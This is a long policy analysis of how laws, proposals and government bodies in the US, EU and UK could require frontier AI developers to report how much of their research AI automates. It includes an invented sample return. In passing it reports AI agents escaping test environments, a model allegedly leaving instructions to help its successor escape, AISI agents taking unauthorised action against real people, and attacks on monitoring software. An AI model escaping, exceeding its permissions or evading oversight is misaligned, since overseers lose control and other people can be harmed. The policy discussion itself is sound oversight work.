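The code comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring companies to report on research automation. One measure, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), requires the company to describe how it has used the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Another requires a high-level description of the techniques and assets, including other AI systems, that the company plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. A company could respond to both measures in a few sentences without giving any figures. The code also lists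 the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

### Does the EU Act cover a model that never leaves the company?

Pistillo, who works at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, treats this as an open question and gives arguments on both sides.

The argument for coverage is that the Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives an unreleased coding agent to its staff in Paris would seem to meet that definition. The Act also applies to AI users located in the EU, and to companies elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU. A developer with all its researchers in California would have a better chance of falling outside the Act.

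Opponents can reply that this wording covers AI systems, while the rules on systemic risk cover models. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing them on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines that as supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. This definition is hard to apply to a model that no outsider can use, and Apollo Research acknowledges that this leaves some uncertainty.

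The Act also has two exceptions for research. One exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo argues that this exception ends when a company starts using the system internally, because internal use counts as putting it into service. The other exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. On Pistillo's reading, a model that also helps the legal department would not qualify. It is also debatable whether building the next commercial product counts as scientific research.

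Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, can be cited both for and against covering unreleased models. It says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even where the Act would exempt other models used for purely internal processes. But it also says that the definition should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. The case for coverage is therefore good for an unreleased model used throughout the company, but weaker for one used only for AI research, which is the use that matters most for acceleration.

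The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how it interprets the rules on general-purpose models. They are not binding, but the Commission will base enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

The question matters less if the company does plan to sell the model in the EU. Pistillo points out that a provider of a covered model must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including during development. The company in the test case should therefore already be assessing those risks, although its report would not be due until release.

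### The test case under each law

Few rules elsewhere would apply to the developer. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments and algorithm filings from some public services, but they exclude organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to assess the risks of models above a compute threshold and send the results to the science ministry. The act is aimed at businesses that provide AI to others, so it probably does not cover a model kept in-house.

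| Law | What the developer would have to report | To whom | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | The training run, model security and test results | Commerce Department | While training or planning to train | No |
| California's SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on its own reasonable schedule | No |
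| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same kind of summary | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | How it has used the model to develop other models, if the Act covers the model | AI Office | By release, and possibly never if there is no release | A summary at most |
| China's 2023 measures | Nothing | | | |

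The developer could comply with all of these without revealing that AI does half of its research or that progress has doubled.

SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its published framework. If the framework included a threshold like Anthropic's and promised certain steps once the pace of AI progress doubled, the developer would be legally required to take those steps. But the developer decides whether to include such a threshold, and can later remove it if it publishes the change and a justification.

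Under the EU code, the developer might also disclose some of this information indirectly. If it has signed the code and sells an older model in the EU, its report on that model should mention any unreleased AI it plans to use to improve the model.

### Why a risk assessment doesn't measure automation

A risk assessment covers whether a model is likely to cause a catastrophe. Its result can change independently of the degree of automation, which is the share of research that AI does. In August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", and METR also judged it low, even though AI's share of the work was rising steeply. A regulator who saw only the rating would have missed that rise.

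A developer could honestly report low risk in four quarterly summaries while AI's share of its research rises from 10% to 20%, 35% and then 50%. The regulator would not see this trend unless the developer reported the same few figures each time, such as AI's share of the work, the compute used for internal inference and the rate of improvement on a fixed set of tests.

Those figures could not replace the risk assessment, because a company that automates half of its research and checks the results carefully may be safer than one that automates a fifth without checking the results.

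Lawmakers have good reason to be wary of writing particular metrics into a statute. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law passed in 2024 might have named a benchmark that every leading model has since saturated. This is a better argument for letting an agency update the list of figures, as New York's office may be able to do, than for having no list.

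Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material risks, which could include a doubling of the pace of AI research. Securities law has led Anthropic to warn investors that it was close to its own threshold, a more direct statement than these AI laws require. But the duty to disclose exists to protect investors, and it doesn't require regular figures on research.

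### The first year of compliance

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws with a track record, and the main public dispute over compliance with it concerns OpenAI. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking the law at least three times. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI says it will assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Its published reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers.

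OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. The allegation is plausible given the text of the law, which requires a company to follow its framework and publish summaries of its assessments under it. OpenAI may have made the assessments without publishing them, but that would resolve only part of the complaint.

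The Midas Project can't take the matter to court, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, roughly one hour of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which is about $9 billion a year.

The case also shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. It is almost impossible to show that a developer broke a promise to "consider" a risk, whereas a failure to set specific tiers it had promised can be detected. If companies are penalized for breaking their promises but face no minimum standards for what they must promise, they could write vaguer frameworks.

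Official information about these filings will be limited. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which California accepts both incident reports and internal-use summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly reports on incidents from January 1, 2027, but Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters that these will not identify the models involved. The law does not require the office to publish anything about the internal-use summaries, not even how many companies sent one. The escapes of July 2026 fell below the threshold, so the first report could leave out the best-known incidents of the year.

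The quality of the summaries will depend partly on whether anyone at the receiving office can question them. New York will charge large developers the full cost of running its office. SB 53 has no such fee and creates no specialist unit. However, the Office of Emergency Services has recruited at least one person who knows the subject, Michael Chen, who helped write a study of the law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

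*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), published in November, treats SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then checks what they say. It finds that California still has to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to possible recursive self-improvement. State officials seem to agree on the last point, since their recommendations that month included transparency into automated research (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

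Europe has even less of a record. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance (European Commission, 2025).

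## Proposals to make companies report research automation

No law in force requires companies to report how much of their research is done by AI. Several groups have proposed such a law since June 2026, and some of the demand comes from inside the industry. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic joined Chan, Winter and colleagues in a September paper calling for mandatory reporting. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development.

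### What the main proposals would require

The most detailed plan is in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its schedule is based on the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A developer would report on its research automation every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. In October the group proposed a framework that would tell the government more about how AI is used to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

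The August blueprint would require companies to report, as their main figure, the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four broad categories of research. A company could add its own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the AI's work is worth, but only as a supplement. It would also have to report how much of the AI's output people examine. The requirement would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

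The government would receive the filings in confidence. The public would get summaries of the part on safety and oversight, along with periodic reports on the industry. No developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, but the regulator could examine a company that reported a high level of automation or demand more detailed reports from it. Each developer's safety framework would also have to state in advance when automation requires a response and when work must stop, so a filing could show that the company had broken its own rules.

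Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report to governments and outside auditors on three subjects: how likely an intelligence explosion is, whether one has begun, and how well people oversee the AI. To help judge the first, companies would report how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AIs that do research. Analysts need that split to estimate the returns to research effort, which must exceed one for progress to keep accelerating. Published central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the returns stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

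Chan and colleagues also suggest embedded auditors, who would supervise a company from within. They list possible responses to a high reading but don't set a numerical threshold for any of them. These responses include a limit on how fast capabilities grow, a way to shut down high-stakes experiments, and a rule that automated research take place on isolated networks.

OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reported early signs of recursive self-improvement in current systems. In September, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It called its own measurements preliminary and hoped that publishing them would lead to shared standards.

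The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, replied to the June proposal that such standards, metrics for recursive self-improvement and a body of certified assessors do not exist yet. It expects them to take years to build, and sees the main hazard as a law taking effect before anyone can carry it out. The institute has since begun its own work on thresholds. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements of people and AI call for stronger safeguards. Under that approach, a company's duties would depend on how it had set up its research as well as on how much of the work AI did.

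The objection about sequence is strong against a law that punishes companies for crossing a threshold nobody can yet measure, but much weaker against a duty to report chip-hours, headcount and spending, which companies already record.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) list many of the same metrics and want companies to publish them, but they oppose requiring this by law. They would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

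| Proposal | What companies report | When | Who gets it | What a high reading leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Compute for autonomous work, and human review of it | Every quarter, and after a material change | Federal regulator, with some public summaries | Examination, stricter reporting, or steps in the company's own framework |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | Automation, pace, spending split, oversight | Standard reports, with no threshold named | Governments and outside auditors | A choice of responses, including a speed limit |
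| OpenAI | Progress towards recursive self-improvement | Continuously | The public | Public debate, and a promise to slow or stop if safeguards fall short |
| Fist and colleagues | Much the same metrics, voluntarily | When companies choose | Mostly the public | Incentives to move resources to safety work or to wider use of AI |

### The bills before Congress

The bills in Congress mostly follow the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would require developers to disclose information about frontier models and undergo a form of third-party audit, and would ban them from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compares its transparency rules to those of California and New York.

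In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. Fist and colleagues describe three duties that cover internal models. A developer would have to explain in its public framework how it reviews risk assessments before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these duties requires a figure for research automation, so officials would have no figure to act on if automation were high.

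The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer. A company would have to report an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But a company whose agents do half of its research on instructions from staff could argue that it has nothing to report, because the agents were prompted. Deleting "unprompted" would make the bill far more useful for monitoring, although the government would then receive reports about nearly every leading model.

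Senators have been working on broader measures. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Ten days later, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain companies.

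In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Evidence that AI did most of a company's research would therefore not be enough to stop a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a similar standard of proof but would let senior officials halt the work before going to court. The halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

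Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that wording. Even a federal law that looks strong could leave officials knowing less than they do now if it replaced California's quarterly summaries without requiring companies to report on internal models. The August blueprint avoids this by letting a federal filing replace a state one only where the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well.

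### Defining a reportable level of automation

A law could define automation by the share of tasks AI does, by how closely people supervise it, or by how fast progress is.

The share of tasks done by AI is the most intuitive measure, but it depends on how the company counts tasks. Suppose a team has ten kinds of task that used to take people 100 hours in total, and AI now does the six shortest, which took 12 of those hours. AI's share is 60% by number of tasks and 12% by time. Weighting by time is better because a company can't change the result by splitting tasks up. But the weights become less reliable as automation proceeds, because once people haven't done a task for a year, they can only guess how long it would take them.

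A definition based on supervision addresses the main safety concern more directly. In 2024 a group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help, but they did not say what counts as approval. Under a test proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, people must be able to step in before the AI's output enters the wider research process, and must actually do so. They must also have enough information to judge whether the system is safe, review rules that give them real control, and little enough output to review that they have time to assess each action. A supervisor who has to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which would be too little for most research code.

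People ultimately want to know about progress, and a definition based on it would still apply however companies organised their research. But it would make a poor legal trigger. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a company's lawyers could defend a figure above or below a doubling. The acceleration also appears only after the automation that caused it.

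A sensible rule would use supervision to decide when a company must file an extra report, and collect the other figures every quarter whatever their level. For example, a company would report a material change if, since its last filing:

- the share of research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, weighted by the time people would need, has risen by ten percentage points
- AI has begun to make a kind of decision that a person used to approve, such as whether to start a large training run
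- the share of AI's work that people examine has fallen by half.

Anthropic's figure for the first of these rose 25 points between March and August 2026. At that rate, a rule requiring an extra report after each ten-point rise would have led to one about every two months, which is often enough to be informative without producing more reports than people would read.

Any such numbers will become outdated. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition of frontier models burdens fairly harmless ones. The compute threshold could also quickly become too narrow. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about 1.3 × 10²⁵, and wouldn't be covered.

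Supporters reply that Congress should write only the broad categories into the statute and leave the details to a regulator, who would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle. That answers the objection if the cycle is short, but it doesn't fix a flaw in the blueprint's coverage rule. The rule covers only companies that meet both the compute and the spending tests, so a company could spend billions of dollars on research agents and file nothing if it kept every training run below 10²⁶ operations. A test based on total research compute would cover such a company.

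### Dates, events, figures and words

Reports filed on fixed dates let a regulator track changes over time, and filing one implies nothing about whether a company is dangerous. However, a change may go unreported until the next filing date. Reports triggered by events are faster, but the company decides whether an event has happened.

The blueprint rightly combines the two, but its four-day deadline runs from when the company discovers the change. A company that measured its automation only once a quarter would not discover changes between measurements. The law would have to require measurement at least monthly for the short deadline to make much difference.

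*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) also supports the SEC model. It proposes that listed companies report AI incidents promptly and describe their AI risks in annual reports, with a focus on material effects on the business rather than what it calls "abstract capabilities". This would inform investors and the public largely through existing reporting systems. But a company could automate most of its research without any effect on that quarter's accounts. Large private companies would also be exempt unless Congress tightened the rules on who must report, as the paper recommends.

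The choice between figures and written descriptions is easier, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A regulator can compare figures from five companies, but only a description can explain how a company decides to give its agents wider permissions, which Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report. California now receives only descriptions, which a company can fill with reassuring generalities.

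### A sample return

The company and all the numbers in the following return are invented. The last column rates how much room the company has to make each line look better or worse than it is.

| Line | Last quarter | This quarter | Room to dress it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research compute, million H100-equivalent hours | 750 | 900 | Little: cloud bills and electricity use provide a check |
| 2. Share for large training runs | 30% | 30% | Little: few runs, all well documented |
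| 3. Share for experiments that people mainly designed | 38% | 28% | A lot: a small human edit can change the label |
| 4. Share for experiments that AI mainly designed | 16% | 22% | A lot: as for line 3 |
| 5. Share for running research agents | 16% | 20% | Some: the company could book agents as product testing |
| 6. Research staff | 1,950 | 2,000 | Little: payroll records |
| 7. Spending on staff / training and experiments / agents, $ billion | 0.59 / 1.39 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 1.58 / 0.40 | Some: the company chooses how to spread the cost of its own chips |
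| 8. Work AI completed with only high-level supervision | 29% | 38% | A lot: the company's own model rates the work |
| 9. AI changes to research code per day | 7,000 | 12,000 | Some: agents can bundle changes or split them |
| 10. Share of those changes that a person examined | 40% | 25% | Some: opening a file could count |
| 11. Average time per examined change | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | Some: a file can stay open unread |
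| 12. Major decisions that followed AI's advice with little change | 3 of 12 | 5 of 14 | A lot: staff may not admit it |
| 13. Compute needed for a fixed score, compared with a year earlier | 36% | 30% | Some: the company picks the models to compare |
| 14. Acceleration factor since 2024, with interval | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.3) | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.6) | A lot: depends on the baseline and the tests |
| 15. Times an AI system left its permitted environment | 1 | 2 | Some: depends on what counts |
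| 16. Biggest change in how research is done | Agents began to draft follow-up experiments | Agents propose most follow-up experiments, and team leads approve them in batches each morning | A lot, but an examiner can ask to see a batch |

The company has no material change to report on this return. The supervised share in line 8 rose nine points, one point short of the trigger. Team leads still approve the experiments in line 16, at least formally. The share of changes that people examine fell by more than a third but less than half.

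The lines are more worrying when read together. Last quarter people spent 280 hours a day examining AI changes (2,800 changes at six minutes each). This quarter they spent 150 hours a day (3,000 changes at three minutes each). Human review time fell by almost half while the AI's output rose by 71%, which a regulator who looked only for crossed thresholds would miss.

The return also shows how easily a company could hide a rise in automation. AI-designed experiments and research agents together took 42% of research compute, up from 32%. If the company relabelled experiments that used 12% of compute as human-designed because someone had edited them, the total would be 30%, and automation would appear to have fallen. The blueprint's main measure, the share of compute used for autonomous work, has the same weakness, because someone has to decide which work was autonomous even though computers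 record the chip-hours.

A small audit could catch this. After the relabelling, the company would claim that AI designed a fifth of its experiments, weighted by compute, when the true share was 44%. An auditor who drew 200 experiments at random, in proportion to the compute each used, would find about 88 designed by AI. If the company's claim were true, the expected number would be about 40, and chance would rarely push it above 52.

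Supporters have another, only partly convincing answer to gaming, which is that a company has little reason to cheat if truthful figures never bring a penalty. Under the blueprint, a high figure can still lead to an examination or show that the company must halt work under its own framework, and a company in a close race would have a strong incentive to avoid either. Protection for honest filers helps with careless errors and mild embarrassment, but the figures would still need checking.

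### Who checks, and at what cost

In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent. Under the August blueprint, government staff would do all the examinations at first, with a standing team for each developer like those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. Accredited private firms could join later, if enough competent ones appear. Developers would pay them through a fund the regulator runs, and no firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

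That design partly addresses the Institute for Security and Technology's concern, since it doesn't depend on certified private assessors. But the government would have to hire the same scarce experts.

The cost to companies is a weaker objection. The imaginary company spends about $10.3 billion a year on research. If ten people worked full time on its reports, and each cost as much as its average researcher ($1.2 million a year), the team would cost $12 million, or about 0.1% of that spending. For a developer that spent $100 million a year on research, the same team would cost 12% of its research spending. Smaller developers would therefore need a shorter form, even if the law covers only a few of them.

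### Would the reports help rivals?

Fist and colleagues think this concern is manageable. They think most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical metrics, so publishing them would change little. They argue that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity for figures on how far a particular company has automated its research. They make an exception for details of new breakthroughs, especially where foreign companies lack the same knowledge.

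The reply holds for most lines of the sample return, which would show a competitor whether it was ahead or behind but not how to catch up. It is weaker for line 16 and for anything about bottlenecks, because an honest description of what changed could point a rival towards a method that works. Those parts belong in confidential filings. But an office with detailed returns from every leading company would attract foreign spies. The blueprint calls for security controls that match this risk, and there are ways to share totals without collecting all the details in one place.

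There is also a case for publishing more than the blueprint proposes. Outside researchers found many of the problems with existing figures, such as Epoch AI's scale and METR's human completion times, because they could see the data. If only a regulator sees the companies' returns, its staff will have to find such mistakes alone. Publishing the more reliable figures, such as total research compute and roughly how it is divided, would let outsiders help while keeping the most revealing material private.

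### Is voluntary disclosure enough?

The best evidence for voluntary disclosure is what OpenAI and Anthropic have already published, much of which no current law required. A mandate could reduce such disclosure. Once a form exists, company lawyers may advise publishing only what it requires, and it would probably leave out unusual but informative details, such as the falling attendance at OpenAI's office hours. Fist and colleagues also want to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse. An administration that held every developer's confidential reports would know which companies were ahead, and could favour or threaten them.

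These are reasons to limit what the government can do with the reports, but they are not good evidence that companies will keep publishing comparable figures unless they are required to. Fist and colleagues themselves find that companies disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. They propose that employees press their leaders to publish, and that industry bodies revive the openness of 2020, when OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail. Companies abandoned that openness as competition grew, and automated research gives them more to protect.

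Voluntary disclosure also fails when it matters most. A company that believed its research was about to accelerate far beyond its rivals' would have the strongest reason to stop publishing, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was hiding something or was just busy. If reporting were required by law, a missing report would at least be a violation that officials could act on. Companies that already publish would also no longer be the only ones revealing their position, which may be one reason OpenAI wants the rule to cover its competitors too.

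## Government bodies that could do the monitoring

Some government body would have to receive such reports, check them and notice when one was missing. The bodies that know the most about AI models usually rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and most of those that can compel companies to provide evidence have few people who could interpret it.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

AISI's original mission, as stated in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, which is close to the job of monitoring AI R&D. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", which Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, said better reflected its focus on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. Its technical team had more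 than 30 researchers by May 2024, and it has attracted top specialists even though companies pay more.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests, including some on simplified AI research tasks. AI models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. These tests measure capability, not the amount of research that companies hand to AI. Yearly figures also go out of date quickly when the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months.

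Evaluators usually cap how much computing power an agent may use on a test, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that raising the cap changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. Suppose last year's model solves 40% of tasks under any cap, while this year's solves 50% under a low cap and 70% under a high one. The measured progress is then 10 percentage points under the low cap and 30 under the high one.

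In autumn 2026 AISI began to address how companies run their research. On October 12 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which describes the practices companies most urgently need and how AISI will develop them with industry. According to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), AISI will also publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

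On November 29 AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", but that it was highly uncertain how far this would go. Burnham then set out four principles, including independent checks on companies by experts who might work inside them.

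### Access by permission

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, MPs were worried by reports that the institute could not test some models before release, even though developers had agreed to such testing. The government later promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, along with weak control over models that companies use internally before release.

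The clearest recent interruption to AISI's access came in September 2026, when the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, about as long as METR needs to measure one model's time horizon.

A British law would have been little help in that dispute, because companies would have faced conflicting instructions from two governments. The Commons committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. Britain could require access to a model as a condition of selling it there, but that wouldn't cover models that companies don't sell.

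Voluntary access can still be extensive. In July 2026 AISI described how it had searched for weaknesses by attacking the software that leading companies use to monitor their internal agents. Companies may be more willing to give this kind of access to a body that can't fine them.

More access also increases the risk of incidents at the institute itself. During a routine cybersecurity test in 2026, AI agents at AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened its security and published an analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted an unapproved attack. A body that held companies' research records as well as their models would need even stronger security.

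### The American centre and the new task force

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI and AISI jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in 2024. In 2026 they found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models at cyberattacks. CAISI has no power of its own to demand a company's research records.

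In a report for the Institute for Progress, Fist and colleagues ask Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and companies directly. Measuring research automation by repeating METR's Anthropic study at four companies twice a year would take about five people. Even at $1 million each, they would cost only about 6% of the proposed budget. Getting companies to open their records would be harder than paying the staff.

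On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). A president can't create new legal powers by announcing a task force, so this one has to rely on those that existing agencies hold. Intelligence agencies may be able to discover whether a Chinese developer has sped up its research, which no other body described here is equipped to do. But American law restricts how they collect information about American companies, so they are less suited to measuring research at OpenAI or Anthropic.

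### What early access reveals about internal models

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut them off. Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, wrote that a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) triggered the controls, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. If so, officials acted on a company's tip rather than their own monitoring. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

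Companies that had seen this happen would find it hard to treat a government request as optional. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In August the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

The administration was refusing to release information about the framework as of early November, The Information reported that month in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders can't check what officials test or whether they ask about internal use. Secrecy also makes accusations of bias hard to answer. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) blames the withdrawal on a six-year-old grudge of Trump's. Published criteria would let readers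 judge whether the government had applied them equally to every company.

Officials learn little about internal models from a framework tied to release. Suppose a company starts using a new model in its own research in February and releases it in June. Officials may first see it in May, after three months of internal use. If the company never releases the model, they may not see it at all. The problem grows as companies become more cautious about release. On November 30 a British MP asked ministers about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Such a pause may protect the public, but it can also delay officials' access to the model, because the 30 days are counted back from the release date.

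Testing a model also can't show how much research it has already done, or whether that research went faster. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, but don't by themselves require a company to report regular figures on how its staff use it.

### The EU AI Office and the international network

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has clearer legal powers over models than AISI or CAISI. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. It can fine a company that refuses or gives false information.

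It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The office could partly avoid this problem by asking how a provider developed a model that is on the EU market, if it needed that information to assess compliance. The answer could show how much of the work AI had done. The office would have to request comparable information repeatedly to see a trend.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI. National institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in 2026 to continue work on best practice in evaluation. Its members have run joint tests of AI agents, but the network has no power over companies, and members can share only what companies let them share.

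It could be more useful for setting standards. The Institute for Progress report recommends that countries with such institutes work together on guidelines for managing the risks of automated research and on technical means of verification. If the institutes agreed on one definition of AI-led work, a company could prepare the same figures for all of them, and readers could compare companies across countries.

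### Legislatures as monitors

Legislatures can question both companies and the officials who are supposed to watch them. In November 2026 the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposed a special committee of both houses of Congress, arguing that the potential threat from automated AI research is significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

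Existing congressional committees divide responsibility for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), the House science committee oversees NIST, and therefore CAISI, while the homeland security committees have been handling bills on government purchases of AI and on weapons risks. A joint committee could hire a single expert staff and track the same figures over several years.

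From 1946 to 1977 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw a technology that, like AI, was secret and fast-moving, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The 2011 joint select committee on the federal deficit is a less encouraging precedent, because it reached no agreement by its deadline. The atomic committee is the better model, since monitoring is easier for members than agreeing on a budget, but it depended on the legal duty to supply information. Without a similar duty, an AI committee would have to press for each document.

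Events in 2026 show how much monitoring by government bodies depends on formal powers. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped test environments (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. But the Democrats were in the minority, and only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make the companies' chief executives testify under oath (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

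METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic has become a test of such powers. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White 2026), repeating the company's argument that the redacted information could speed up other developers.

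Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that this was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11. This answers White's reason well, since MPs don't develop AI models, though every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. A Commons committee can formally demand papers, but Parliament has no practical way to punish a refusal.

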